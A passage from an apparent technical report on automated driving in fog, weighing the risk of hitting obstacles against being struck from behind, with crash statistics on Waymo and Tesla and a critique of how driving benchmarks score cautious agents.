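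An agent that obeyed its sight limit would therefore be slower than almost everyone around it. In 50 m visibility, a follower driving at the average speed of 82 km/h can avoid hitting the agent if the agent is going faster than about 29 km/h. But the agent must also be safe from fast drivers. The standard deviation of speeds on I-77 stayed at about 14 to 15 km/h however thick the fog was, so a driver two standard deviations above the average was going about 112 km/h. To be safe from that driver, the agent has to go at least 58 km/h, which leaves a narrow range of 58 to 65 km/h.

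A car driving at the speed limit can also be hit from behind by a speeding driver. In one collision in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a car travelling 37 km/h over the limit ran into an automated car driving steadily at the limit.

McCann and Fontaine also found that neither the amount nor the type of precipitation improved predictions of speed on I-77 once visibility was included. If this holds elsewhere, drivers respond to how far they can see and allow little for lost grip, even though lost grip lowers the highest safe speed and raises the lowest.

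### Sudden braking

In this case the follower is already close behind and travelling at the agent's speed, so visibility matters less than the gap. If both cars brake equally hard from speed v, the gap only has to cover the follower's reaction distance,

v·t,

or 37.5 m at 25 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The braking rate cancels out.

The follower needs a larger gap if the agent brakes harder than the follower does. If an automatic emergency brake slows the agent at 7 m/s² while the follower brakes at only 4 m/s², the necessary gap grows to 71 m. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance between Human Driven and Driverless* (2020) models this pairing of a human driver and a driverless car that brakes automatically, and notes that the real braking distance depends on each vehicle's brakes.

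Gentle braking needs far less room, because the follower can brake harder than the agent and catch up. If the agent brakes at a lower rate b, the gap must be at least

½·b·t²·a/(a − b),

provided the speeds match before the agent's car comes to a stop. For a follower who brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s, the necessary gaps are:

| Agent's braking | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.5 m |
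| 2 m/s² | 4.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | 13.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 37.5 m |
| 7 m/s² | 71 m |

The risk also depends on how long the agent brakes. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for one second because of a false alarm and then holds its speed, the follower needs a gap of only 6 m. The same false alarm is much more dangerous if the agent keeps braking until it stops.

An agent that brakes gently spends longer above its sight limit. Slowing from 25 to 18 m/s takes 75 m at 2 m/s², but 38 m at 4 m/s². The agent can brake gently if it recognises a fog bank from far away, but if it drives into a dust cloud with a sharp edge, it must either surprise the driver behind by braking hard or drive too fast for what it can see.

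### How closely do people follow in fog?

Many drivers follow too closely to be safe if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. In clear daytime weather on the M4, between 14% and 19% of the vehicles in each lane were less than 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. When visibility fell to about 150 m, the share rose to between 33% and 42%. In the worst case that White and Jeffery describe, at night in the middle lane, the most common gap was 0.75 seconds at about 60 km/h, which is less than 13 m.

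At 60 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs a gap of 25 m to avoid hitting the car ahead if both cars brake equally hard. At half that gap, a follower braking at 4 m/s² would avoid a collision only if the car ahead braked at no more than about 2.9 m/s². If both braked at 4 m/s², the follower would hit the car ahead with a speed difference of about 22 km/h.

Later studies, mostly in driving simulators, had more mixed results. In *Car following decisions under three visibility conditions and two speeds*, drivers at 80 km/h in fog split into two groups. One group stayed close enough to see the car ahead, with gaps shorter than the recommended time, while the other dropped back until it was out of sight. Kang, Ni and Andersen (2008) asked drivers to keep a set distance in five densities of fog and found that they followed more closely only in the densest. Abdel-Aty's Florida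 study, *A Comprehensive Investigation of Visibility Problems on Highways*, found that gaps became more uneven and the time to collision shorter as visibility fell.

Drivers who fall back until they can't see a slow agent may come upon it suddenly, while those who stay close risk hitting it when it brakes. The average following distance doesn't describe either group well.

Researchers do not fully understand why people follow so closely in fog, as Saffarian, Happee and de Winter noted in *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (2012). Drivers on the M4 did not need to follow so closely to keep the car ahead in view, since even an unlit car would have been visible from about 55 m, or 3.3 seconds at 60 km/h. Caro and colleagues suggest that following closely may have a partial benefit. Moving closer shortened their drivers' response times more in fog than in clear conditions, which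 made up for some of the lost gap. The 1.5 seconds in the calculations above may therefore be too pessimistic for an attentive driver close behind.

White and Jeffery offer another explanation that matters more for an agent. At night, the driver at the front of a queue may see only 50 m of unlit road, while the drivers behind see tail lamps from 150 m and want to go faster, so they catch up and bunch together. An agent that limits its speed to suit how far it can see would often lead such a queue. Its steady speed may be safe for each driver who catches up, but once they have bunched up behind it, any hard braking is much more dangerous than on an empty road.

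### Stopping in the lane

When the car ahead has stopped, the speed difference equals the follower's speed. A driver at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 37.5 m while reacting and 78 m while braking, so stopping takes about 116 m. If visibility is 50 m, the driver has 12.5 m left for braking and hits the stopped car at 82 km/h. Even a driver who has already slowed to 82 km/h, the average speed on I-77 in thick fog, needs 100 m to stop.

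The risk of being hit from behind doesn't depend on why the agent stopped. An agent that drives within its sight limit and stops correctly behind a broken-down lorry is as exposed as one that stops because its cameras are blinded, though the second could have kept moving. Tail lamps help, but in fog a following driver can hardly tell a stopped car's lamps from a moving car's until the gap has visibly shrunk.

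McCann and Fontaine counted 58 crashes on I-77 between 2010 and 2014 in which visibility was below 197 m. Of these, 64% were rear-end collisions and 45% involved three or more vehicles, compared with 25% and 10% in clear conditions. The descriptions in 42 of the 58 police reports included the phrase "slow or stopped traffic ahead". Many of these crashes were secondary, with drivers running into traffic that an earlier crash had stopped.

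On the worst day, at the end of March 2013, 96 vehicles crashed in a series of 17 collisions, and three people died (Gonzales and Fontaine, 2018, *Impacts of the I-77 Variable Speed Limit System on Speed and Crash*). Visibility at the worst spots was 51 m, less than half the distance a driver at 90 km/h needs to stop.

These records are strong evidence against stopping in a fast lane in fog, but weaker evidence against driving slowly, because the police phrase covers both slow and stopped traffic. The 58 crashes also happened on only ten days, so a few pile-ups account for much of the pattern.

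### What happens when everyone slows down?

An agent that slows down alone creates a speed difference with the vehicles behind it. A speed limit that changes with visibility is meant to slow those vehicles too. Virginia introduced one on I-77 in October 2016. Its engineers feared that posting the speed given by the stopping-distance formula would also widen speed differences, because only some drivers would obey it. They set the limits between that speed and the speed people were driving.

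At the site with measurements from before and after, average speeds in fog fell by about 3 to 8 km/h under these compromise limits, and speeds varied less, although the concern had been that they would vary more. Drivers still went much faster than the signs allowed. Where the limit was 48 km/h in the foggiest stretch, they averaged about 84 km/h. An agent that obeyed the sign would have been about 36 km/h slower than the average vehicle, and an alert driver behind it would have needed to see it from about 28 m away to avoid hitting it.

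Gonzales and Fontaine found only two fog crashes in the system's first 11 months, compared with about ten per year previously. Since the earlier crashes were concentrated on a few days, one year with few crashes could be luck. The U.S. Department of Transportation's later *Before-and-After Study of Freeway Variable Speed Limit Installations Estimated Crash Reductions* (2022) found no significant change in overall crashes on I-77, but its data covered only ten months of the system's operation, and the system was active about 5% of the time.

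The same analysis estimated that variable speed limits cut crashes by 34% on a motorway in Wyoming and by 29% on one near Atlanta, where rear-end crashes fell by 35%. The Atlanta system responds to traffic rather than fog, so its results support the idea that evening out speeds prevents rear-end collisions, but they provide little evidence about poor visibility.

An older system of signs on the Dutch A16 motorway showed 80 km/h when visibility was between 70 and 140 m, and 60 km/h when it was lower. Drivers slowed by 8 to 10 km/h more than they would have without the signs, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of A16 Motorway Fog-Signaling System with Respect to Driving Behavior*. But McCann and Fontaine, who reviewed the research on the system, note that when visibility was below 35 m, drivers went faster with the signs than without them. Perhaps some of them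 took the posted 60 km/h as a safe speed.

Advisory signs in Utah narrowed the spread of speeds, mainly because cautious drivers sped up. The average speed rose by 15%, although the road had also gained a lane. The narrower spread reduces the risk of being hit from behind, but the drivers who sped up were also less able to stop for something in the road.

### Do slower cars crash more often?

The idea that slow cars are dangerous comes largely from Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon compared the estimated speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers in crashes with the measured speeds of 290,000 drivers on the same American roads. By day, 84 vehicles were involved in crashes for every 100 million miles driven at around 110 km/h. The rate was 223 at around 65 km/h and 43,238 at 35 km/h or less. Plotted against speed, the crash rate formed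 a U, with its lowest point near or somewhat above the average speed.

He also looked at pairs of cars in rear-end collisions. In a third of these pairs, the two cars' speeds differed by at least 48 km/h before the collision, compared with 1% of pairs in normal traffic. This fits the follower's limit well, since the distance a follower needs grows faster than the speed difference.

The very high crash rate for the slowest cars is much less convincing. Vehicles at 35 km/h or less made up about a fifth of those in daytime crashes but only 0.1% of the recorded mileage. Solomon's team measured normal speeds at sites chosen to represent each road, away from places that slowed traffic. A car hit while braking to turn into a driveway therefore counted as a slow crash, but cars that made the same turn safely hardly appeared in the slow mileage. Solomon acknowledged that up to half of the crashes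 at 16 to 48 km/h might have happened at intersections, but he argued that removing them would not change the basic shape of the curve.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) describes a later study in Indiana that tried to exclude turning vehicles, which accounted for 44% of its crashes. The study combined trained crash investigators with speed sensors in the road. Without turning vehicles, crash risk barely changed with speed for vehicles within about 25 km/h of the average. Vehicles much faster or much slower than average still had about six times the average risk. However, the study covered only 114 crashes, so its estimate for very slow vehicles is based on few cases.

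Other results in the same review are also mixed for slow drivers. An Australian study that asked drivers about their past crashes found more crashes among fast drivers but no increase among slow ones. It observed no drivers as slow as Solomon's slowest, so it could not test the slow extreme of the U-shaped curve. Another Australian study, in 60 km/h zones, found the lowest risk of an injury crash at or below the median speed. In Britain, drivers repeatedly observed going much slower or faster than surrounding traffic had more crashes, but drivers observed only once showed no such pattern.

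Theory still gives good reason to expect some extra risk from slowing down. Hauer calculated in 1971 that a driver at the median speed has the fewest encounters with other vehicles, because slower drivers are overtaken more and faster drivers overtake more. Each encounter could lead to a collision, though in clear weather it is usually harmless. Fog makes each encounter riskier because the faster driver has less time to react.

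Some later studies compared whole roads and found more deaths where speeds varied more. This does not show that an individual slow car is in danger. *A Case Controlled Study of Driving Speed and Crash Risk* warns that patterns in such combined data can differ from the relationship for individual vehicles, or even be the opposite of it.

The Indiana result is the most useful for an agent. An agent driving at its sight limit of 65 km/h in 90 km/h traffic would be 25 km/h slower than average, which is at the edge of the flat part of the curve. At 36 km/h, the lower end of its range in 50 m visibility, the agent would be 54 km/h slower, a difference that was common in Solomon's rear-end crashes but rare in normal traffic. An agent that can choose its speed should therefore drive near the top of its range. None of these studies has separate results for fog, where the flat part may well be narrower.

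### Which collision is worse?

When no speed satisfies both limits, the agent can only choose which collision to risk and how severe it would be. The next table uses 20 m visibility, traffic at 90 km/h and the same reaction times and braking as before. The second column gives the speed at which the agent would hit a stopped car, and the third gives the speed difference at which a following vehicle would hit the agent.

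| Agent's steady speed | Striking a stopped car | Being struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | – | 90 km/h |
| 39 km/h | 0 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 61 km/h | 51 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 86 km/h | 0 km/h |

If two cars of equal weight collide and move on together, each changes speed by about half the difference between their speeds. The Federal Highway Administration cites research in which a driver's risk of death rose with roughly the fourth power of that change. By that rule, a collision at 51 km/h is about 4.5 times as deadly as one at 35 km/h. If stopped cars and fast followers were equally common, an agent at 50 km/h would cause fewer than half as many deaths as one at 39 km/h, even though the faster agent risks both hitting a stopped car and being hit from behind, while the slower one risks only one of these.

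A car coming up from behind and a stopped car ahead are not equally common. On an empty road at night there may be nobody behind, so the agent should drive slowly enough to stop. On a busy motorway, somebody will almost certainly come up from behind, while a stopped car in the lane is rare. This favours a higher speed, as long as most followers do drive at 90 km/h and cannot see the agent sooner than assumed.

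The case for slowing down is stronger if a person is standing in the road, as in the fatal crash in Arizona. According to figures quoted by the Federal Highway Administration, 5% of pedestrians died when a vehicle hit them at 32 km/h, 45% at 48 km/h and 85% at 64 km/h. An agent travelling at 61 km/h would hit the pedestrian at 51 km/h, while one travelling at 39 km/h would stop in time. The occupants of a car hit from behind at 51 km/h have a body shell, seats and belts to protect them, which a pedestrian does not.

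Heavy vehicles, however, make slowing down more dangerous. Lorries made up 27% of the traffic on the Virginia road, and White and Jeffery note that lorries often need more distance to stop than cars do. When a lorry hits a car a twentieth of its weight from behind, the car's speed rises by about 95% of the difference between their speeds, compared with half if both weighed the same. With a difference of 51 km/h, the car's speed would rise by about 49 km/h.

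Hitting the car ahead can also lead to a second collision. If the agent hits a stopped car in 20 m visibility, both cars are likely to end up stationary in the lane. The next driver, at 90 km/h, would travel 37.5 m before starting to brake, and so would hit them at full speed.

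## How often are automated cars hit from behind, and does weather change it?

On city streets, other vehicles rear-end driverless Waymo taxis about as often per mile as they rear-end human-driven cars. Waymos rarely hit the car ahead and have few crashes of other kinds, so being hit from behind makes up a large share of their crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage by city but not by weather, so we can't tell from these figures whether rain or fog changes the risk.

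### A large share of a small number

Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures for crashes in which somebody was injured include:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
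|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of human drivers' crashes and 48% of Waymo's. Waymo still had only about half as many of them as expected, at 0.32 per million miles instead of 0.62. They make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes because its other crash types were even further below their expected rates.

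Insurance claims fit this explanation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower than those of human drivers, and its injury claims 92% lower. These were liability claims, which other people make when they hold Waymo responsible, so a driver who rear-ends a Waymo stopped at a red light seldom has grounds for one.

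The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found a low overall crash rate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

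### Hitting and being hit

Waymo's front-to-rear figures combine crashes in which a Waymo hit another vehicle with those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, separates the two for all US operators of automated cars. Jang compares the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA to a national sample of police-recorded crashes.

Jang studied rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that led to at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. For every 100 crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind, there were about 12 in which a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal, as expected when most rear-end crashes involve one striking and one struck vehicle. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the figure is 14 per 100, but the interval of 0 to 45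 is too wide to conclude much about the other operators.

Applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's totals gives a rough estimate of how often Waymos were struck from behind. This puts half of the expected human crashes and about 79 (88 / 1.12) of Waymo's injury crashes in the struck-from-behind group.

| Struck from behind in 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury | about 85 | about 79 |
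| Crashes with an airbag deployment | about 29 | about 30 |

Almost all of Waymo's improvement in front-to-rear crashes comes from its cars hitting fewer vehicles. Other drivers still hit Waymo's cars from behind in about 0.3 injury crashes per million miles, close to the human average. Jang's ratio may not hold exactly for Waymo's more recent driving, but this hardly affects the result. Even if the other vehicle was the one that struck Waymo's car in all 88 of its injury crashes, that would be only slightly more than the 85 expected.

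Empty cars make Waymo's injury figure look better than it should. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. An empty Waymo has nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. The airbag figures should depend less on whether anyone is in the car, and they show no improvement.

Differences in reporting have the opposite effect, because operators of automated cars report their crashes more completely than human drivers do. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash figures for unreported crashes but not the airbag-crash figures, so the true human figure in the second row may be higher. The evidence is only precise enough to say that automated cars are hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars.

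The pattern predates today's driverless services. Jang cites an analysis of California's test-vehicle reports from 2014 to 2017, which found that in most crashes another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, a Waymo hit another car from behind only once, in a simulation of what would have happened without the operator after the other car cut in and braked immediately.

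### Did the car's own braking contribute?

If automated cars often braked for no reason, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. The rates are roughly equal, so unnecessary braking probably doesn't have a large effect, although smoother driving at other times could offset a smaller one.

Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking in whether cars were moving when they were hit from behind. Automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. Jang concludes that the data do not show that abrupt braking raises the rate at which other vehicles hit automated cars. But this test is weak, because a driver who follows too closely can hit a braking car before it stops, and that car then counts as moving. More abrupt braking could therefore lower the stationary share.

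Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, or 62%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
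| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Waymo probably drove at least 100 million miles in this period, so the rate was no more than about 0.5 per million miles. That is higher than the estimate from Waymo's own totals, partly because it includes crashes in which an airbag deployed but no one was hurt. One of the crashes was fatal. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was leaving the road for a car park, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car.

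In about half of the 48 crashes, the Waymo had stopped where any driver would have had to stop. This classification doesn't show whether it braked unusually hard on the way to the light. The car's own choices could most easily have contributed to the 19 crashes that happened when it was moving or yielding, and to the four that happened when it had picked a place to stop for a passenger.

Understanding AI found only a couple of possible cases of false braking. In one, the Waymo car stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the car started to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights. Waymo did not explain why.

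Braking for a real hazard can surprise a following driver too. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and moved into the right lane after a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A test vehicle from Zoox, another robotaxi company, braked in a left-turn lane because an oncoming car had accelerated abruptly, and the driver behind ran into the Zoox vehicle.

The true number of false-braking cases could be higher, because the operators write the descriptions. When Jang had a language model identify the striking vehicle from the descriptions alone, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Descriptions that can obscure who hit whom are a poor guide to whether a car braked too hard or for no reason.

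### When a stopped car causes a crash without being hit

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car was not qualified to drive on freeways, so it stopped in the right lane about 30 m past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles drove around it safely over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV tried to pass and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

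Rain may have made it harder for the other drivers to see or avoid each other, but it did not make the Waymo stop. The crash does not count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers because nothing touched the Waymo. The company leaves out such crashes because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fairer, but the crash rate then leaves out some of the harm an agent can cause by stopping in a lane of moving traffic.

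An automated car can also brake hard in traffic without being hit. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami said a Waymo braked hard when it reached the edge of its service area during a construction detour, and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

A fault that affects a whole fleet is even more dangerous. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes appear to have followed. Widespread fog could have a similar effect if every car in a fleet detected poor camera visibility in the same way and responded by stopping in its lane. The Chinese government does not publish crash data, so there is no Apollo Go crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

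### Two deaths on freeways

Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance on. The connection to driver assistance became public only in August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

The first death was on Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. Police said a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was standing in the centre lane when a lorry hit it from behind, despite the driver's attempt to avoid it, and pushed it into the side of a second lorry (ClickOrlando, 2025). The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*).

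The second crash was on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October. A pickup truck struck another 2020 Model 3 across its entire rear. Tesla's report lists clear weather and no unusual road conditions (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*).

In both reports, Tesla gave the car's speed as 0 mph and marked driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". These entries show that the system was on, but not why the car stopped. It might have braked for a hazard that was not there, or stopped deliberately because the driver no longer responded, as many driver-assistance systems do. Popa notes that Tesla blacked out the crash description and the software version in both reports, so outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

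The software version would also show whether an end-to-end agent was driving. "Verified Engaged" can mean either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. A reasonably recent version of FSD was probably one that Tesla describes as end-to-end.

The Arizona crash cannot be a case of an agent stopping because of fog or rain, and the cause of the Florida stop is unknown, so neither belongs with the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating. But the two deaths show how dangerous it is to stop in a fast lane, even when there is no fog, as in Arizona.

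NHTSA closed its false-braking investigation in July 2026, citing a low hazard. That assessment can be true of false braking in general even if a few stops are deadly, because most false alarms don't stop a car on a freeway.

### Rain and fog in the crash data

Operators record the weather in their reports to NHTSA, so crashes in rain can be counted, but calculating the risk also requires knowing how many miles were driven in rain. If 10% of the collisions from behind happen in rain, rain roughly doubles the risk if 5% of the miles are driven in it, and makes no difference if 10% are. Jang compares types of crash without using mileage, and does not break down the rear-end results by weather.

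Mileage data for human drivers are also a problem. Waymo says it has only an annual average, which can't be adjusted even for time of day. It argues that comparing drivers in the same places accounts for many differences in conditions, but that works for weather only if both groups drive in it. Robotaxi operators suspend service in severe weather, while many people keep driving, and their crashes count towards the human average. Suspending service may be the right decision, but it makes robotaxis look safer by comparison and removes the drives that would show how they handle severe weather.

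Even with perfect records, there may be too few crashes to detect an effect of weather. Suppose 5% of Waymo's miles were in rain. If rain made no difference, about 4 of the estimated 79 injury crashes in which a Waymo car was struck from behind would have happened in rain. If rain doubled the risk, there would be about 8. But even if rain made no difference, there would be 8 or more about 5% of the time by chance, so a doubling would be barely detectable.

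The data are far too sparse to show whether thick fog changes how often automated cars are hit from behind. If thick fog accounted for one mile in 1,000, fewer than 0.1 such crashes would be expected in it. Even if fog made them ten times as likely, the most probable number would still be zero.

Comparing cities does not isolate the effect of weather. San Francisco is much foggier than Phoenix, and Waymo's injury crash rate is slightly higher there, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.56. But the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the two cities evidently differ in far more than fog. None of Waymo's cities in this comparison gets much snow.

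Poor light affects cameras in some of the same ways as rain and fog. Jang describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The vehicles with automation or assistance were less likely to crash in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Low sun and fading light could be part of the reason. The result covers all types of crash and combines cars that drive themselves with cars that a person supervises, so it cannot show that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind more often in poor light.

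### What carries over to camera-only agents

Waymo's cars combine cameras with LiDAR and radar, as do those of Zoox and of Cruise, which supplied many of the earlier crash reports. Their software also has more internal structure than a typical end-to-end agent. Almost everything known about how often other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind therefore comes from systems that differ from camera-only, end-to-end agents.

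Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is much closer to the driving agents this report covers, since it relies on cameras and on software that Tesla describes as end-to-end. Understanding AI counted two injury crashes there in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. The fleet is too small for these counts to give a reliable rate, and Tesla blacks out the crash descriptions, so it's unclear who hit whom.

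Some of Waymo's results should apply to any automated car. Half of the 48 collisions from behind were at stop signs or traffic lights, where a driver looking at a phone can hit the car ahead whatever sensors that car has. That part of the risk would remain even if an end-to-end agent never braked without reason.

How often an agent slows or stops in bad weather depends heavily on its sensors. Fog barely weakens radar, so a Waymo may still detect a moving car ahead when its cameras show only grey. A camera-only agent in the same fog has to drive more slowly or risk braking late and hard. On a freeway, the car behind also approaches much faster than on the city streets covered by Waymo's comparison.

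## How can a test tell useful caution from harmful caution?

A test can tell useful caution from harmful caution if it counts collisions where the agent hits something separately from those where it is hit from behind, and if the drivers behind it see no farther in fog than people do. None of the common tests of end-to-end agents meets both conditions. Some leave out collisions from behind, and others combine both kinds in one total. The traffic behind the agent usually either cannot brake or sees perfectly in any fog.

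Researchers have long known that braking to avoid one collision can cause another. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, gives the example of a driver who must brake for a pedestrian but may be hit by a car approaching rapidly from behind if they brake too hard. Commonly used scores don't measure how well an agent handles that situation.

### What each measure rewards

The table shows how each measure treats an agent that drives slowly, and one that another vehicle hits from behind.

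| Measure | Driving slowly | Being struck from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Position error on recordings | An error, unless the human driver was equally slow | Not measured |
| Collision rate on recordings | No direct effect | Counts like any other overlap |
| NAVSIM score | Lowers the progress term | Does not count, unless the agent was changing lanes |
| CARLA driving score | Can lower the score at four checks along the route | Counts if the agent's car was moving |
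| Bench2Drive success rate | No effect if the agent finishes in time | Fails the route if the agent's car was moving |
| Bench2Drive efficiency | Lowers it | Not measured |

An agent minimizes position error in fog by matching the speed the human driver chose. On I-77, nearly all drivers in thick fog went too fast to stop within the distance they could see. An agent that copied them would get an excellent position error, while one that drove slowly enough to stop within that distance would get a poor one.

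NAVSIM, in its original version, simulates an agent's plan for the next four seconds and calculates

score = N · D · (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12.

NAVSIM scores a driving agent on its progress and on whether it avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable area, never comes too close to colliding, and gives a comfortable ride. It measures progress against the distance that a rule-based planner could safely cover. The planner is given every vehicle's position, so fog does not slow it down. An agent that drives at 65 km/h where the planner would drive at 90 km/h covers 72% of the distance and scores at most 88 out of 100, while one that stands still can score 58.

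NAVSIM takes its rules about fault from nuPlan, an earlier planning benchmark. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses similar rules and describes them in detail. The agent is not at fault if its car is stationary at the moment of contact. It is at fault if the other vehicle is stationary, or is ahead and the agent closes in on it. When another vehicle drives into the agent from behind, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* counts the agent as at fault only if it was changing lanes, meaning it overlapped two lanes and was drifting sideways.

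These rules are sensible for assigning blame, but they measure danger poorly. If an agent stops in a fast lane because of a patch of fog and another vehicle runs into it, the rules don't count the collision against the agent and penalize it only for lost progress.

CARLA's published rules for the driving score make no exception for collisions from behind, but the open-source code ignores any collision that happens while the agent's car is moving at less than 0.1 m/s. An agent that has stopped in its lane therefore loses no points if a lorry hits it from behind, while an agent hit while driving steadily at 60 km/h loses 41 of its 100 points (100 / 1.7 leaves 59). In fog, this penalises the safer behaviour, because a stopped car is in much more danger than a moving one.

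The minimum-speed rule has the opposite effect. In the current version of the score, each of the four checks can add as much as 0.4 to the sum of penalties. An agent that crawls along the whole route without touching anything could therefore score 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 38 points, while one that hits a pedestrian but otherwise drives perfectly scores 50. The rule measures something useful, because the speed difference from nearby traffic largely determines whether a following vehicle can slow down in time, but the driving score combines that measurement with everything else.

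Under the older formula, an agent could raise its score by stopping in the road. Zimmerlin and colleagues had TransFuser++ set its target speed to zero after about 1.5 km on routes that average more than 12 km. Its completion fell from 69% to 11%, but its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 because it had less time to commit infractions. The new formula removes this incentive. If infractions with a total weight of k are spread evenly over a route, an agent that completes a fraction x of it scores 100x / (1 + kx), which always increases with x.

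Bench2Drive counts a route as a success only if the driving score is 100, so a single collision of any severity fails it. It also reports efficiency, the agent's speed as a percentage of the speed of nearby vehicles. Published values go well above 100%, which means the agent was overtaking the traffic. A higher value counts as better, even though in fog it could mean the agent did not slow down.

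*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) came closer to separating the two risks. It kept separate counts of drives that failed because the car did not move and drives that ended in a collision, and noted that more throttle reduces the first count and raises the second. It then added the two into one error rate, which gives a failure to move the same weight as a crash.

### Recorded traffic cannot brake

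When the other cars follow recorded paths, an agent that drives only slightly too slowly will be hit. Suppose a recorded car is 20 m behind the agent and moving at 10 m/s. If the agent drives at 9 m/s, that car will hit it after 20 seconds, even in clear weather.

*AETHER* (2026), a testbed built from reconstructed driving scenes, measures the size of this effect. It compared four agents, including TransFuser and UniAD, in 656 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same scene, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths in one and reacted to the agent in the other.

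With replayed traffic, the agent was not at fault in 200 collisions with other vehicles, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the agent's fault by 28 per 100 runs (95% interval 20 to 38). If all 200 collisions came from these 656 runs, reactive traffic prevented most of them. Collisions that were the agent's fault rose by 4 per 100 runs, but the interval includes zero.

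In most of these collisions, the agent was probably just driving a little more slowly than the person in the original recording. The agent had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6% of the collisions, and it was stationary in 10%.

A fog test with replayed traffic would penalise any agent that slows down, whether or not slowing down was right, because the recorded cars behind it don't react. Leaving out collisions that are not the agent's fault, as NAVSIM does, removes these artificial collisions but also ignores the real risk of being hit from behind.

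### Simulated drivers see through fog

Traffic that reacts has the opposite problem. In CARLA, a program called the traffic manager drives the other cars. It gets every vehicle's exact position and speed from the simulator and uses no camera images, so even in 20 m visibility, a car behind the agent doesn't slow down for the fog or detect the agent any later than on a clear day.

Simulated followers also react much faster than people. CARLA benchmarks usually advance in steps of 0.05 seconds. At 25 m/s, a follower that responds within one step needs a gap of only 1.25 m if both cars brake equally hard, compared with 37.5 m for a human driver.

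Collisions from behind can still happen in CARLA, but they depend on how the agent moves and how the following car is programmed. Fog can affect them only by changing what the agent does.

So replayed traffic exaggerates the risk of being hit from behind, and CARLA's traffic probably understates it. If an agent slows down in CARLA's fog and nothing hits it, that is very weak evidence that slowing down was safe.

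### A higher score for driving into parked cars

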